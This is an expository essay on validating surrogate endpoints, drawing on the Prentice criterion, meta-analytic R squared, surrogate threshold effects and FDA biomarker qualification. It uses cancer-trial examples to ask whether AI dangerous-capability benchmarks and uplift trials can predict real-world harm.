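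Berger (2004) pointed out in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that the Prentice criterion alone supports an inference in only one direction. If it holds, a treatment that changes the true endpoint must also change the surrogate, but the converse may not be true. Drug regulators need the converse, because they see the surrogate improve and want to conclude that patients benefit.

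The Prentice criterion supports the inference that AI developers need. If the criterion held and a model had no effect at all on the surrogate, the developer could conclude that the model adds no harm. A non-significant result does not establish that the model had no effect on the surrogate.

### An invented example: written plans

Suppose novices attempt a harmless laboratory workflow, some with an AI assistant and some without. The surrogate is whether a novice first writes a sound plan, and the endpoint it stands for is whether the novice completes the workflow. All the numbers are invented.

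| | Share with a sound plan | Success among those with one | Success among the rest | Overall completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20% | 15% | 2% | 4.6% |
| Assistant, plans as useful as before | 60% | 15% | 2% | 9.8% |
| Assistant, novices understand their plans less well | 60% | 5% | 2% | 3.8% |

Without the assistant, the completion rate is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2% = 4.6%. The assistant triples the share of novices with a sound plan, from 20% to 60%. If those plans are as useful as before, the completion rate rises to 0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 2% = 9.8%. The Prentice criterion holds in this case, and an evaluator who looked only at the plans would correctly conclude that the assistant helps.

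But people often understand a plan less well when someone else wrote it. If only 5% of those with a sound plan now succeed, completion falls to 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 2% = 3.8%, which is lower than with no assistant. The evaluator would see no sign of this in the plans. The assistant greatly increases the number of sound plans, and in both groups novices with a sound plan succeed more often than novices without one. This is the surrogate paradox, which led to patient deaths in CAST.

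The success rate among people with plans can also fall when the assistant makes nobody worse at the work. Suppose it only gives plans to people who would otherwise have had none, and they still succeed 2% of the time, while those who would have written a plan anyway still succeed 15% of the time. The success rate among everyone with a plan then drops to 6.3%, while the overall success rate stays at 4.6%. The assistant has produced many more plans but no more completed work, because writing a plan was mostly a sign of skill. Only the further drop from 6.3% to 5% means that the assistant made some people worse at the work.

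In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of these:

- The treatment has an effect that bypasses the surrogate and works in the opposite direction.
- Something else, such as skill, influences both the surrogate and the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in people for whom it matters little, and not in those for whom it matters.

It follows that certain conditions exclude the paradox. Let U stand for everything about a person that influences both the surrogate and the outcome, such as laboratory experience, and suppose higher values of S and T are better. A treatment given at random cannot lower the average outcome if all of the following hold for people with any given U:

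- The treatment never makes high surrogate values less likely: P(S > s | Z = 1, U) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0, U) for every s.
- A higher surrogate value never goes with a lower average outcome: E(T | S = s, Z, U) does not fall as s rises.
- At a fixed surrogate value, the treatment never lowers the average outcome: E(T | S = s, Z = 1, U) ≥ E(T | S = s, Z = 0, U).

A stricter set of conditions, from 2007, allowed no effect except through the surrogate. Under either set, nobody can measure everything that belongs in U, so investigators have to argue for the conditions from what they know of the disease. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that can be tested because they involve only observed data. These conditions are more useful in medicine, where trials record outcomes, than for catastrophic misuse.

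For a release decision, the condition on the treatment's effect at a fixed surrogate value must be reversed. The developer wants to conclude that a model with no effect on the score has no effect on harm, so at any given score, the model must never *increase* what people manage to do. A model that is good at teaching people to carry out their plans violates this condition, but an evaluator who counts plans would not notice.

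### Measuring how much the surrogate captures

The Prentice criterion is hard to confirm even with good data, because it states that a difference is exactly zero. Trials can find a difference, but failing to find one may only mean that the trial was too small. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the effect on the true endpoint, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

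PE = 1 − β_S / β.

A surrogate that meets the criterion has a proportion explained (PE) of 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE was above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

A trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol drug, followed 3,806 middle-aged men for about seven years. In that time, 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's effect, as a log odds ratio, was −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year halved it to −0.131, which was no longer statistically significant. The proportion of the effect explained by cholesterol was thus 0.50, but its confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

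So the data were compatible with cholesterol explaining almost none of the benefit or all of it. Freedman and colleagues also noted that a single cholesterol reading is a noisy measure of a man's usual level. Adjusting for a noisy measure removes too little of the treatment effect, so even a perfect surrogate would appear to explain only part of the benefit.

The interval was wide because PE has β in the denominator, so PE can take almost any value when the estimate of β is poor. Freedman and colleagues calculated that β should be at least four times its standard error for a reasonably precise estimate of PE, but in the cholestyramine trial it was just over twice. Researchers who have measured the effect on the true endpoint that well have little need for a surrogate.

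PE is not really a proportion either, because it can exceed 1. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports a PE of 1.34 for time to progression as a surrogate for survival in two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Adjusting for time to progression had changed the sign of the estimated effect on survival. There is also no single β_S to put in the formula if the treatment changes the relationship between surrogate and outcome. In the written-plan example with poorly understood plans, the assistant lowers success by ten percentage points among people with a sound plan and has no effect among the rest.

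Buyse and Molenberghs preferred to keep two questions apart. For the effect of the treatment they used the relative effect,

RE = β / α,

where α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate. For individual patients they used the adjusted association, ρ, which measures how closely surrogate and outcome go together among people on the same treatment. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, then showed that, for normally distributed endpoints, PE mixes these two quantities with something irrelevant:

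PE = λ × ρ / RE,

where λ is the spread of the true endpoint divided by the spread of the surrogate. A change in the surrogate's spread alone changes PE, even if the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly throughout.

An eye-disease trial with 190 patients shows how much the measures can differ. Buyse and Molenberghs asked whether losing two lines on a reading chart at six months could stand in for losing three lines at one year. The drug, interferon alpha, made patients' sight worse, about equally on both outcomes. RE was 0.94, which looks excellent, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. PE was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Only the adjusted association was clear, as patients who lost two lines by six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three by one year. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval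 for RE to between 0.73 and 1.20.

In the written-plan example, measured in percentage points for simplicity, RE is 5.2 / 40 = 0.13 when the plans are as useful as before and −0.8 / 40 = −0.02 when novices understand them less well. An evaluator who applied the 0.13 from the first assistant to the second would predict a rise in completion when completion actually fell. Molenberghs and colleagues raise this objection to RE in general, arguing that an RE from a single trial is useful for prediction only if the ratio is the same across trials, which a single trial cannot show.

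### Equal scores, unequal harm

For a dangerous capability evaluation, the Prentice criterion requires that any two models with the same score lead to the same amount of harm. No single score in use today plausibly meets this requirement.

One way models differ is in how well they teach. Suppose two assistants both raise the share of novices with a sound plan from 20% to 60%. With the first, 15% of the novices with a sound plan succeed. With the second, which is better at explaining why a step went wrong, 30% do. If 2% of novices without a sound plan succeed in either case, overall completion is 9.8% with the first assistant and 18.8% with the second, but both would score the same on an evaluation of written plans.

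Models also differ in persistence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents with a specific weakness that severely limits their practical use even as their benchmark scores rise. Fixing that weakness might greatly change what a model can finish while barely changing its score.

Safeguards and reach also affect how much harm a model does. Jin and colleagues' definition of dangerous capability excludes any filtering of a model's answers after it has written them, and their tests exclude long autonomous tasks and image or sound generation. These limits are sensible for a test, but each allows two models with equal scores to do different amounts of harm. If ten times as many would-be attackers use one of two otherwise identical models, that model will contribute to roughly ten times as many successful attacks.

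As a partial remedy in cancer trials, Prentice suggested recording where a tumour returns as well as whether it returns. If the location affects survival, the surrogate then captures more of the treatment's effect. Evaluators can likewise measure how well a model teaches, completes long tasks and resists misuse, as well as what it knows, and test the product with its safeguards switched on. But Freedman and colleagues found that the more categories a surrogate has, the less statistical power a trial has to detect that the surrogate fails the criterion. Evaluators can also only forecast the product's reach until it is released.

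A further limitation of a benchmark is that it produces one score for the whole model and none for the people who use it. In a medical trial, each patient has a blood pressure, so researchers can compare treated and untreated patients with the same reading. Checking the criterion for a benchmark would instead mean comparing the harm from several models with equal scores. An uplift trial is closer to the medical case because every participant has a result, and evaluators could follow the same people from a written plan to the laboratory.

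### Can a surrogate be useful without meeting the criterion?

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about many surrogates meeting the criterion, and pointed to a large American trial that had reduced people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. According to Alonso and colleagues, Prentice wrote in 2000 that the aim had been to stress how special the circumstances must be before an early measure gives direct information about a later outcome, and never to encourage people to adopt the criteria.

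If almost nothing passes, the test may be too strict. Buyse and colleagues call the conditions informative but not strict requirements, and Prentice agreed that measures that fail are often still worth studying. A surrogate that captures most of an effect can support a decision if the part it misses is small enough. An evaluator confident that 5% to 30% of novices with a sound plan would succeed could put completion between 3.8% and 18.8%. That range is wide, but it might still rule out the worst outcomes people fear from a model.

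A weaker condition would often be enough for a safety decision about AI. Suppose nobody can complete the work without a sound plan. If only 1% of novices produce one with the model's help, at most 1% will finish, however well the model teaches. This surrogate fails the Prentice criterion, because people with a sound plan may be more likely to finish with one model's help than with another's, but it still puts an upper limit on the danger.

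The ceiling is only as reliable as the claim that the step is necessary. In the invented example, 2% of people without a sound plan finished anyway, and a real attacker might buy a plan, copy one or do without. The ceiling also depends on the test eliciting the model's full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement of research aims, concludes that current tests are in general not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability.

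The case for a useful but imperfect surrogate depends on evidence about what it misses. For AI, evaluators can collect that evidence only between the steps towards harm that are safe to test, such as written plans and harmless laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on safe tasks does not always predict real outcomes, especially when people work with AI. They propose describing tasks along several dimensions to show how close a safe task is to the dangerous one, and first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. This would show how similar tasks must be for results on one to predict results on another, but a prediction about the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation.

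A new model raises the same problem for a surrogate as a new drug does. Buyse and Molenberghs caution that even a validated surrogate becomes doubtful when a new treatment works differently from the ones used to validate it. Prentice was willing to apply a surrogate from one mammography programme to a similar one, and a minor model update may be comparable. But a model that can watch a novice's experiment through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen works differently from an older one that only answers written questions, so a relationship between score and harm measured on the older model may not hold for the new one.

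## Testing a surrogate across many studies

With twenty or fifty trials, but not with one, researchers can check whether the ratio between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome will hold for the next treatment. Buyse and colleagues built a method for this in 2000, and the Institute for Progress describes it as the main approach to validating surrogates today. Researchers who use it have to show that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome, by a predictable amount, but not that the surrogate captures everything a treatment does.

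### The method step by step

Suppose several trials each compared a treatment with a control and recorded both endpoints for every patient. S, T and Z mean the same as before, with Z = 1 for treated patients, and the subscripts stand for patient j in trial i. Researchers start by fitting two simple models within each trial:

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i × Z_ij + error

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i × Z_ij + error

Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β_i is its effect on the true endpoint. Each trial is one point on a graph, with α_i on the horizontal axis and β_i on the vertical.

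The researchers then fit a line through the points:

β_i = γ₀ + γ₁ × α_i + scatter.

The trial-level R squared is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for:

R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa × d_bb),

where d_aa and d_bb are the variances of the true effects α and β across trials, and d_ab is their covariance. At 1, the effect on the surrogate gives the effect on the true endpoint exactly. At 0, it is no help. (A fuller version also uses each trial's average surrogate level without treatment.)

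The individual-level R squared is the same kind of quantity for patients. It is the squared correlation between S and T after adjustment for trial and treatment:

R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS × σ_TT),

where the σ terms are the variances and covariance of the errors in the two models. A doctor who wants to know a patient's prospects needs this number. A regulator who wants to know whether a drug works needs the trial-level one. Buyse and colleagues wanted both to be close to 1 before calling a surrogate valid.

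They tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients in total, using time to progression as the surrogate for survival. Four data points are too few to fit a line reliably, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level R squared was 0.94 and the individual-level R squared was 0.89.

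They also predicted the result of a trial left out of the fit. In that trial of 274 patients, those on the three-drug combination went about 28% longer without progression than those on two drugs. The fitted line predicted 19% longer survival, and the actual increase was 15%. The prediction was close, but uncertain enough to be compatible with no benefit. The extra survival time would also have been modest, because most patients died within a year of progression.

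The result was different in the eye-disease trial of interferon alpha. A single-trial analysis had been inconclusive. Buyse and colleagues split the patients among the 36 centres that had treated them and tested sight at six months as a surrogate for sight at one year. The R squared was 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level, both of which they judged too low.

Splitting trials by hospital can make a surrogate look better than it is. A hospital with a handful of patients can, by luck, put the healthier ones in the treated group, which raises the apparent effect on both endpoints. The apparent effects can then correlate across hospitals even if the true effects don't. For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that separates true differences between hospitals from this kind of luck. The R squared barely changed, at 0.95, but its standard error rose from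 0.017 to 0.098. For the eye disease, they had difficulty fitting such a model and reported only the simpler analysis.

### How large an effect is large enough?

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed calculating the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. This number is more practical than an R squared of, say, 0.7, because a regulator can't decide from an R squared what to do with a new drug.

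To find the surrogate threshold effect, researchers draw 95% prediction limits on either side of the line fitted to past trials. The true effect on survival in a new trial should fall within this band. When the effect on the surrogate is small, the band includes zero, so the drug may do nothing for survival. The threshold is the point where the edge of the band crosses zero. The more widely the past trials scatter around the line, the wider the band and the larger the effect on the surrogate must be, and it may need to be larger than any drug can achieve.

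Cancer researchers usually state the threshold as a hazard ratio, the rate of an event on the treatment divided by the rate without it. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) covers ten trials in patients with operable tumours. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Its threshold was 0.93, so a treatment that cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% should also lengthen lives. A new trial only estimates the hazard ratio, so the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93, not just the central estimate.

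A developer who wants to show that an AI model is safe needs the opposite edge of the band, to find how much the model can raise a test score before the upper prediction limit for harm exceeds what people will tolerate. When the points scatter widely, there may be no safe increase, because even a model that leaves the test score unchanged could increase harm by more than people will tolerate.

### Strong for patients, weak for treatments

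Tumour response, meaning that a tumour shrinks by a set amount, is an example of how much the two levels can differ. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but a drug that shrinks more tumours does not necessarily save lives.

*Relation between tumour response to first-line chemotherapy and survival* (Buyse, Thirion and colleagues, 2000) analysed 25 trials in advanced colorectal cancer. Tumours shrank in 22% of patients on experimental treatments and 12% of those on standard ones, but the death rate was only 10% lower with the experimental treatments. A treatment that halved the odds of a tumour failing to respond would be expected to cut the odds of death by just 6%. Differences in response explained less than half of the variation in survival benefit between trials, so a good response rate in one trial was a poor guide to the treatment's effect on survival.

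Breast cancer looks similar. Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression*, found that patients who responded had 2.9 times the odds of surviving past any given time. The correlation between a drug's effect on response and its effect on survival was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 1.44. (The approximation behind the interval lets it run past 1, which no correlation can do.)

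Part of the explanation may be that patients whose tumours shrink have slower cancers or stronger bodies, and would have lived longer on any drug. Similarly, in the invented example of written plans, a sound plan was partly a sign of skill. If an evaluator finds that novices with better plans do better in the laboratory, that is evidence at the individual level, but it doesn't show that a model which improves plans more will improve laboratory work more.

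### Colorectal and breast cancer compared

Progression-free survival is considered a better surrogate than tumour response, at least in colorectal cancer. The figures in the table below come from several analyses. Where researchers published a correlation between treatment effects, the table gives its square.

| Trials in advanced cancer | Patients | Rank correlation between the endpoints | Trial-level R² | Threshold hazard ratio |
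|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal, older trials | 3,089 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Colorectal, older trials without one outlier | 2,939 | – | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Colorectal, trials from 1997 to 2006 | 16,762 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Breast, chemotherapy | 3,953 | 0.69 | 0.23 | – |
| Breast, one hormone-sensitive type | 5,324 | – | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In the older trials, the surrogate worked for colorectal cancer but not for breast cancer. The colorectal figure of 0.98 depends heavily on one trial of 150 patients, which showed an extreme benefit on both endpoints and so strongly influenced the fitted line. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it in their main analysis, but they reported that the relationship was much weaker without it. When they fitted the line with a method that resists outliers, the predicted survival benefit fell by nearly half.

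Newer trials weakened the case further. Shi, de Gramont and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Patient Data Analysis of Progression-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival*, pooled 22 of them, giving 43 comparisons between treatments. The treatments differed significantly in progression-free survival in 20 comparisons, but in overall survival in only eight. A new drug would have to cut the risk of progression or death by 43% before researchers could predict that it lengthens lives, compared with 14% based on the older trials.

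Patients had better options by then. They lived about eight months before their disease progressed and nearly ten months afterward, and many went on to other effective drugs. Their survival therefore reflected the effects of those later drugs as well as the first one. Doctors measured progression much as before, but it had become a less valid surrogate because later treatment had improved. The relationship between an AI test score and harm could weaken in the same way if, for example, companies that sell DNA became much better at screening orders.

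In breast cancer trials, the correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.48, with an interval from −0.34 to 1.30, which is compatible with both no relationship and a perfect one. Burzykowski and colleagues point out that the drugs in those trials barely affected overall survival, so there was little variation to predict. The result therefore leaves open whether progression-free survival is a valid surrogate.

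A later analysis, *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, covers 16 trials in one common type of breast cancer, each with at least one group on a hormone-blocking drug. The correlation was 0.72, about the same as in the newer colorectal trials, so the contrast between the two cancers appears in the older data but has mostly disappeared in the newer data. The threshold of 0.60 is still hard to meet, since a drug would have to cut the risk of progression or death by at least 40%.

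*Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) says that researchers must validate the measure separately for each disease and each kind of treatment. Often nobody has done so. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published analysis across trials for 22 of them, and only three had consistently strong associations.

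### Schultzberg's version for AI products

Companies often change the products they build on language models, for example by rewriting a prompt or swapping one model for another. They can score each change on an offline test or run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, asks when the offline test is enough. Each product change corresponds to a trial, where α is the change's effect on the test score and β is its effect on users.

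The paper is about product metrics such as clicks and resolved support requests. It has no data on catastrophic harm, so its results can't be used to estimate how well a biology benchmark predicts an epidemic. But the algebra applies to any test that stands in for an outcome.

Schultzberg proves with two small examples that a surrogate can meet the Prentice criterion without having trial-level validity, and vice versa.

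Suppose each change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and a separate coin toss decides whether it helps or hurts users by one unit. Within any one change, users' outcomes depend on the score alone, with a slope of +1 or −1 if the change adds one point and +½ or −½ if it adds two. The Prentice criterion therefore holds for every change. But the slope differs from change to change, and a new change that adds two points is as likely to hurt users as to help them.

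Suppose every change has the same effect on the score as on users. The score then predicts the effect of the next change perfectly. But the score is a noisy measure for any individual, so someone with the new version will tend to do better than someone with the same score and the old version. The Prentice criterion therefore fails every time, because it requires that the treatment make no further difference at a fixed score.

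For release decisions, this means that current AI tests may still predict differences between models even though they fail the Prentice criterion. It also means that careful work showing how plans lead to laboratory success with one model would not establish that the same holds for the next model.

### Noise can hide a relationship and pooling can invent one

Researchers never see the true effects, only estimates from finite samples. Random error in α and β blurs the points and makes the relationship look weaker. The observed R squared is

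observed R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R²,

where each κ is the reliability of one measurement, meaning the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the noise.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support assistant. The true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so true effects make up 4/5 of the observed variance (κ_S = 0.8). For resolved requests, the true effects and the noise each have a variance of 0.09, so κ_T = 0.5. If the true R squared is 0.6, the observed R squared is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that saw only that figure might throw away a useful test.

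The remedy is to estimate the noise from each experiment's standard error and subtract it. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected estimate was too high by 0.03.

Subtracting one version's score from the other's does not remove the error when the grader is biased towards one of them. Suppose an AI judge marks 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 points then looks like a loss of 0.25. A longer test would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Developers who use automatic graders for dangerous capability evaluations have reason to check for this bias, because a new model that writes differently could look safer than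 it is.

Mixing different kinds of changes creates the opposite problem. Take two classes of changes, perhaps prompt edits and model swaps, and suppose that within each class the test score predicts nothing. In one class, the average effect is −3 on both the score and the outcome. In the other, it is +3 on both. If the variance within each class is 1, the pooled R squared is

9² / [(1 + 9) × (1 + 9)] = 0.81.

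The correlation comes entirely from the difference between model swaps and prompt edits. A team would have learned only that model swaps do better than prompt edits, but it would believe its test could pick out the good prompt edits.

### Ship, test or kill

A team that knows the relationship can turn it into a rule. For the support assistant, the predicted effect on resolved requests, in percentage points, is about

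0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

where x is the observed change in the test score. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. At x = 2.94 the prediction is 0.28, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the chance that the change does no good or does harm is 10%. If the team accepts that risk, it ships anything that gains at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning it kills anything that loses 3.02 points or more, and sends the rest to an A/B test. The upper cut-off is a surrogate threshold effect, with a chosen 10% risk in place of the usual 95% limits.

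Under this rule, the team ships 14% of changes and rejects 6%. The other 80% still need an experiment, even though an R squared of 0.6 is higher than in the newer colorectal trials. The cut-off for shipping rises to 4.84 points if R squared is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 if it is 0.9.

These figures assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. In simulations, Schultzberg estimated it from 100 to 400 past changes and set the rule to keep wrong releases below 5%. The average rate was well below that, but the rate exceeded 5% for one in five simulated teams with 100 past changes and for 6% of teams with 400. The rule also depends on the effects being normally distributed. When a fifth of the changes came from a group with a weaker relationship, unknown to the team, the estimated R squared was still about right, but 26% of shipped changes did no good or did harm, instead of the intended 10%.

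For a test on real data, Schultzberg used the archive of Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 pairs of headlines, the corrected R squared was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The cut-off for shipping was 134 points, but no change on the scale can exceed 100, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test.

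The result is limited evidence against AI judges, because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one and Upworthy was famous for tempting headlines. Schultzberg says an eval aimed at engagement might do better. The example does show that the method can reject an eval that precisely measures the wrong thing.

### What would count as a trial of a dangerous capability?

To apply the method to dangerous capabilities, evaluators would need many randomised comparisons between people with a model and people without it. In each comparison, they would measure the model's effect on a written benchmark and its effect on harmless real work, and the two measurements together would supply one data point.

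Testing more models is the obvious way to add data points, but Schultzberg calls comparing benchmarks across models the extreme case of pooling, because the models differ so much in overall ability. A 2026 model beats a 2024 model at nearly everything, so scores and practical help will rise together across generations even if the test can't distinguish between two models from the same year. This problem matters less when the decision concerns a big jump in ability, as release decisions sometimes do, but then the new model lies beyond all the earlier data points, so the prediction is an extrapolation.

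Evaluators could instead split one trial among several laboratories, as Buyse and colleagues did with hospitals. This would show whether the relationship is stable across groups of people. But all the data points would concern the same model, and the developer wants to know about the next one.

A better design might test many variants of a model within one large trial. Evaluators could vary how long the model reasons, whether it receives photographs of the experiment and how patiently it explains mistakes. The variants should differ widely in how much they help, since Buyse and colleagues concluded from the colorectal trials that validation needs a range of treatment effects. If every variant helped equally, evaluators could not estimate how effects on the surrogate relate to effects on the real outcome.

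Having the same novices do both the written test and the laboratory work can also make the test look like a better surrogate than it is. By chance, one variant will get the more talented group, which raises its scores on both. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the two effects made a true R squared of 0.6 look like 0.86. Evaluators can avoid this by using separate groups for the two measurements, or by modelling individual results as Buyse and colleagues did.

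So far there is almost no data to plot on the graph. By mid-2026, researchers had published about a dozen trials that compared people with and without a language model on biology tasks. Only two of these took place in a laboratory, one by Hong and colleagues with 153 novices and one by Romero-Severson and colleagues with ten. No study appears to have reported both a benchmark effect and a laboratory effect for the same models and the same kind of people.

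At most one pair of studies is available for this test. Zhang and colleagues measured novices' uplift on written tasks with models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues measured it in the laboratory with models from mid-2025. The participants, tasks and exact models differed. Even if they had all matched, one pair would give only a single ratio between the two uplifts, so we couldn't tell how much that ratio varies.

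Schultzberg's simulations used 100 to 400 pairs. Medical researchers have managed with fewer, but in the colorectal analysis, which had ten, a single small trial can move the R squared from 0.55 to 0.98. When effects varied little between trials, Buyse and colleagues could fit their full model in 98% of simulation runs with 50 trials and 44% with ten.

A hundred laboratory trials the size of Hong and colleagues' would need about 15,000 novices. Shi and colleagues' analysis included more people than that, so the number alone isn't unreasonable. But the cancer trials they analyzed had accumulated over a decade, which is too slow for AI models that go out of date in months.

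Each point would also be imprecise. The trial by Hong and colleagues had a confidence interval of 0.74 to 2.62 as a ratio, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. If the true effects of different models also had a standard deviation of 0.32, so that they typically differed by around 40%, the reliability would be 0.5 and the raw figures would understate any real relationship by half.

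### Why nobody can estimate the last link

With enough money, evaluators could estimate a trial-level R squared between benchmark scores and harmless laboratory work. They cannot do so for catastrophe.

The formula for R²_trial divides by d_bb, the variation between models in their true effect on the outcome. To estimate d_bb, researchers need an observed effect for each model. If no model has yet contributed to a catastrophe, every observed effect is zero. The covariance is then also zero, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined, and the data fit a perfect test as well as they fit a useless one. An R squared of zero, by contrast, would mean that the test is useless.

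A few catastrophes would not solve the problem. Suppose developers could release models one at a time, each for a year, and the models' true effects on the yearly chance of a catastrophe had a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the chance is 2%, the yes-or-no result for each year has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, compared with 0.01² = 0.0001 for the true effects. The reliability is therefore about 0.005, so a true R squared of 0.6 would appear as 0.003 at best. Raising the reliability to 0.5 would take nearly 200 years of observation per model.

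The real situation is worse than the imaginary one because many models are available at once, attackers can use several, and there is no world without the model to serve as a control. Developers also hold back or restrict the models that score worst, so outcomes would come mostly from models that passed. Schultzberg shows that filtering the record in this way can produce badly misleading results. In one example, the true R squared is 0.6 but the estimate is 1, because the noise correction subtracts more variation than the filtered data contain.

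Researchers could count lesser harms, such as foiled plots and small attacks, which are more common than catastrophes. Those counts would be useful, but they would be another surrogate, and nobody has measured how well they predict catastrophe either.

Evidence about the earlier links puts an upper limit on the strength of the whole chain. Suppose a benchmark is related to catastrophe only through real work, and both relationships are linear. The trial-level R squared for the whole chain is then the product of the values for its links. If the benchmark explains 60% of the variation in models' effects on laboratory work, and those effects explain 60% of the variation in harm, the benchmark explains 36% of the variation in harm. A developer who has measured only the link to laboratory work knows that the benchmark explains at most 60% of the variation in harm, but has no data on how far below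 60% the true figure is.

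## What the FDA asks before it accepts a biomarker

Regulators rarely have enough trials to estimate a trial-level R squared well, but they still have to decide which measures drug companies may rely on. The FDA's formal procedure for this is called qualification. It covers biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as blood pressure, a protein in the urine or a shadow on a scan. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker used in place of a clinical outcome, which requires especially strong evidence.

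Congress wrote the procedure into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools* requires applicants to send the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the evidence itself. The FDA can turn them down at any stage. If it qualifies the biomarker, any company may use it for the stated purpose. The FDA has to publish its decisions, and it can withdraw or change a qualification when new information casts doubt on it.

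For most biomarkers, a company instead persuades the FDA to accept the measure for one particular drug. The next company may have to make the case again.

### Need, context of use, risk and evidence

The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) describes what applicants should show. They first explain why the biomarker is needed, including what is wrong with the existing measures and what the new one would add. They then state a context of use, which is the exact purpose, population and decision for which they want the FDA to accept the measure. The statement includes the kind of biomarker, the stage of drug development, the patients and, where it matters, how the drug works.

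A measurement can suit some contexts and not others. One proposal the FDA reviewed was to use knee scans to find people whose arthritis was likely to worsen within 48 months, so that trials could recruit them. The scans might do that well and still be useless for judging whether a drug works. Residual superoxide could also have helped researchers find the patients with chronic granulomatous disease who were most at risk, although it did not reflect the benefit of interferon gamma.

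Applicants must also say what would happen if the measure proved wrong. The FDA gives the example of a safety biomarker meant to warn early that a drug is toxic. Trial volunteers may be harmed if it misses the toxicity, and a company may abandon a good drug if it gives a false alarm. Researchers can reduce both risks by using the new biomarker alongside their existing safety checks.

The FDA accepts more uncertainty about a biomarker when the benefits of using it far outweigh the risks, or when something else would catch a mistake. It sets no numerical standard for how strongly a biomarker must predict the outcome. Instead, it looks at the strength of the association, the biological reasons to expect one, and whether independent studies agree. This flexibility makes sense for measures as different as a knee scan and a liver enzyme, but it leaves applicants unsure how much evidence will be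 enough.

The same reasoning applies to a virology benchmark. It could be good enough for choosing which models to put through an expensive laboratory trial, yet far too weak for deciding which models to release without one. A mistaken high score in the first case would waste money on a trial, but a mistaken low score in the second could lead a developer to release a dangerous model to the public.

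### Measuring well and predicting well

The FDA distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Analytical validation shows that a test measures what it is meant to measure, accurately and repeatably. Clinical validation shows that the measurement is related to the outcome closely enough for the context of use.

A measure can meet one requirement and fail the other. The heartbeat recordings in CAST were accurate, but what they measured was a poor guide to survival. The superoxide test of 1991 may have had the opposite problem and been too crude to measure accurately.

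Researchers can't fully separate the work, though. They need a reliable test before they can choose a cut-off, such as the level that counts as abnormal, and they need the cut-off before they can check that the test is precise enough near it. The FDA expects researchers to go back and forth somewhat, but it wants the test validated before they run the studies that confirm the link to the outcome.

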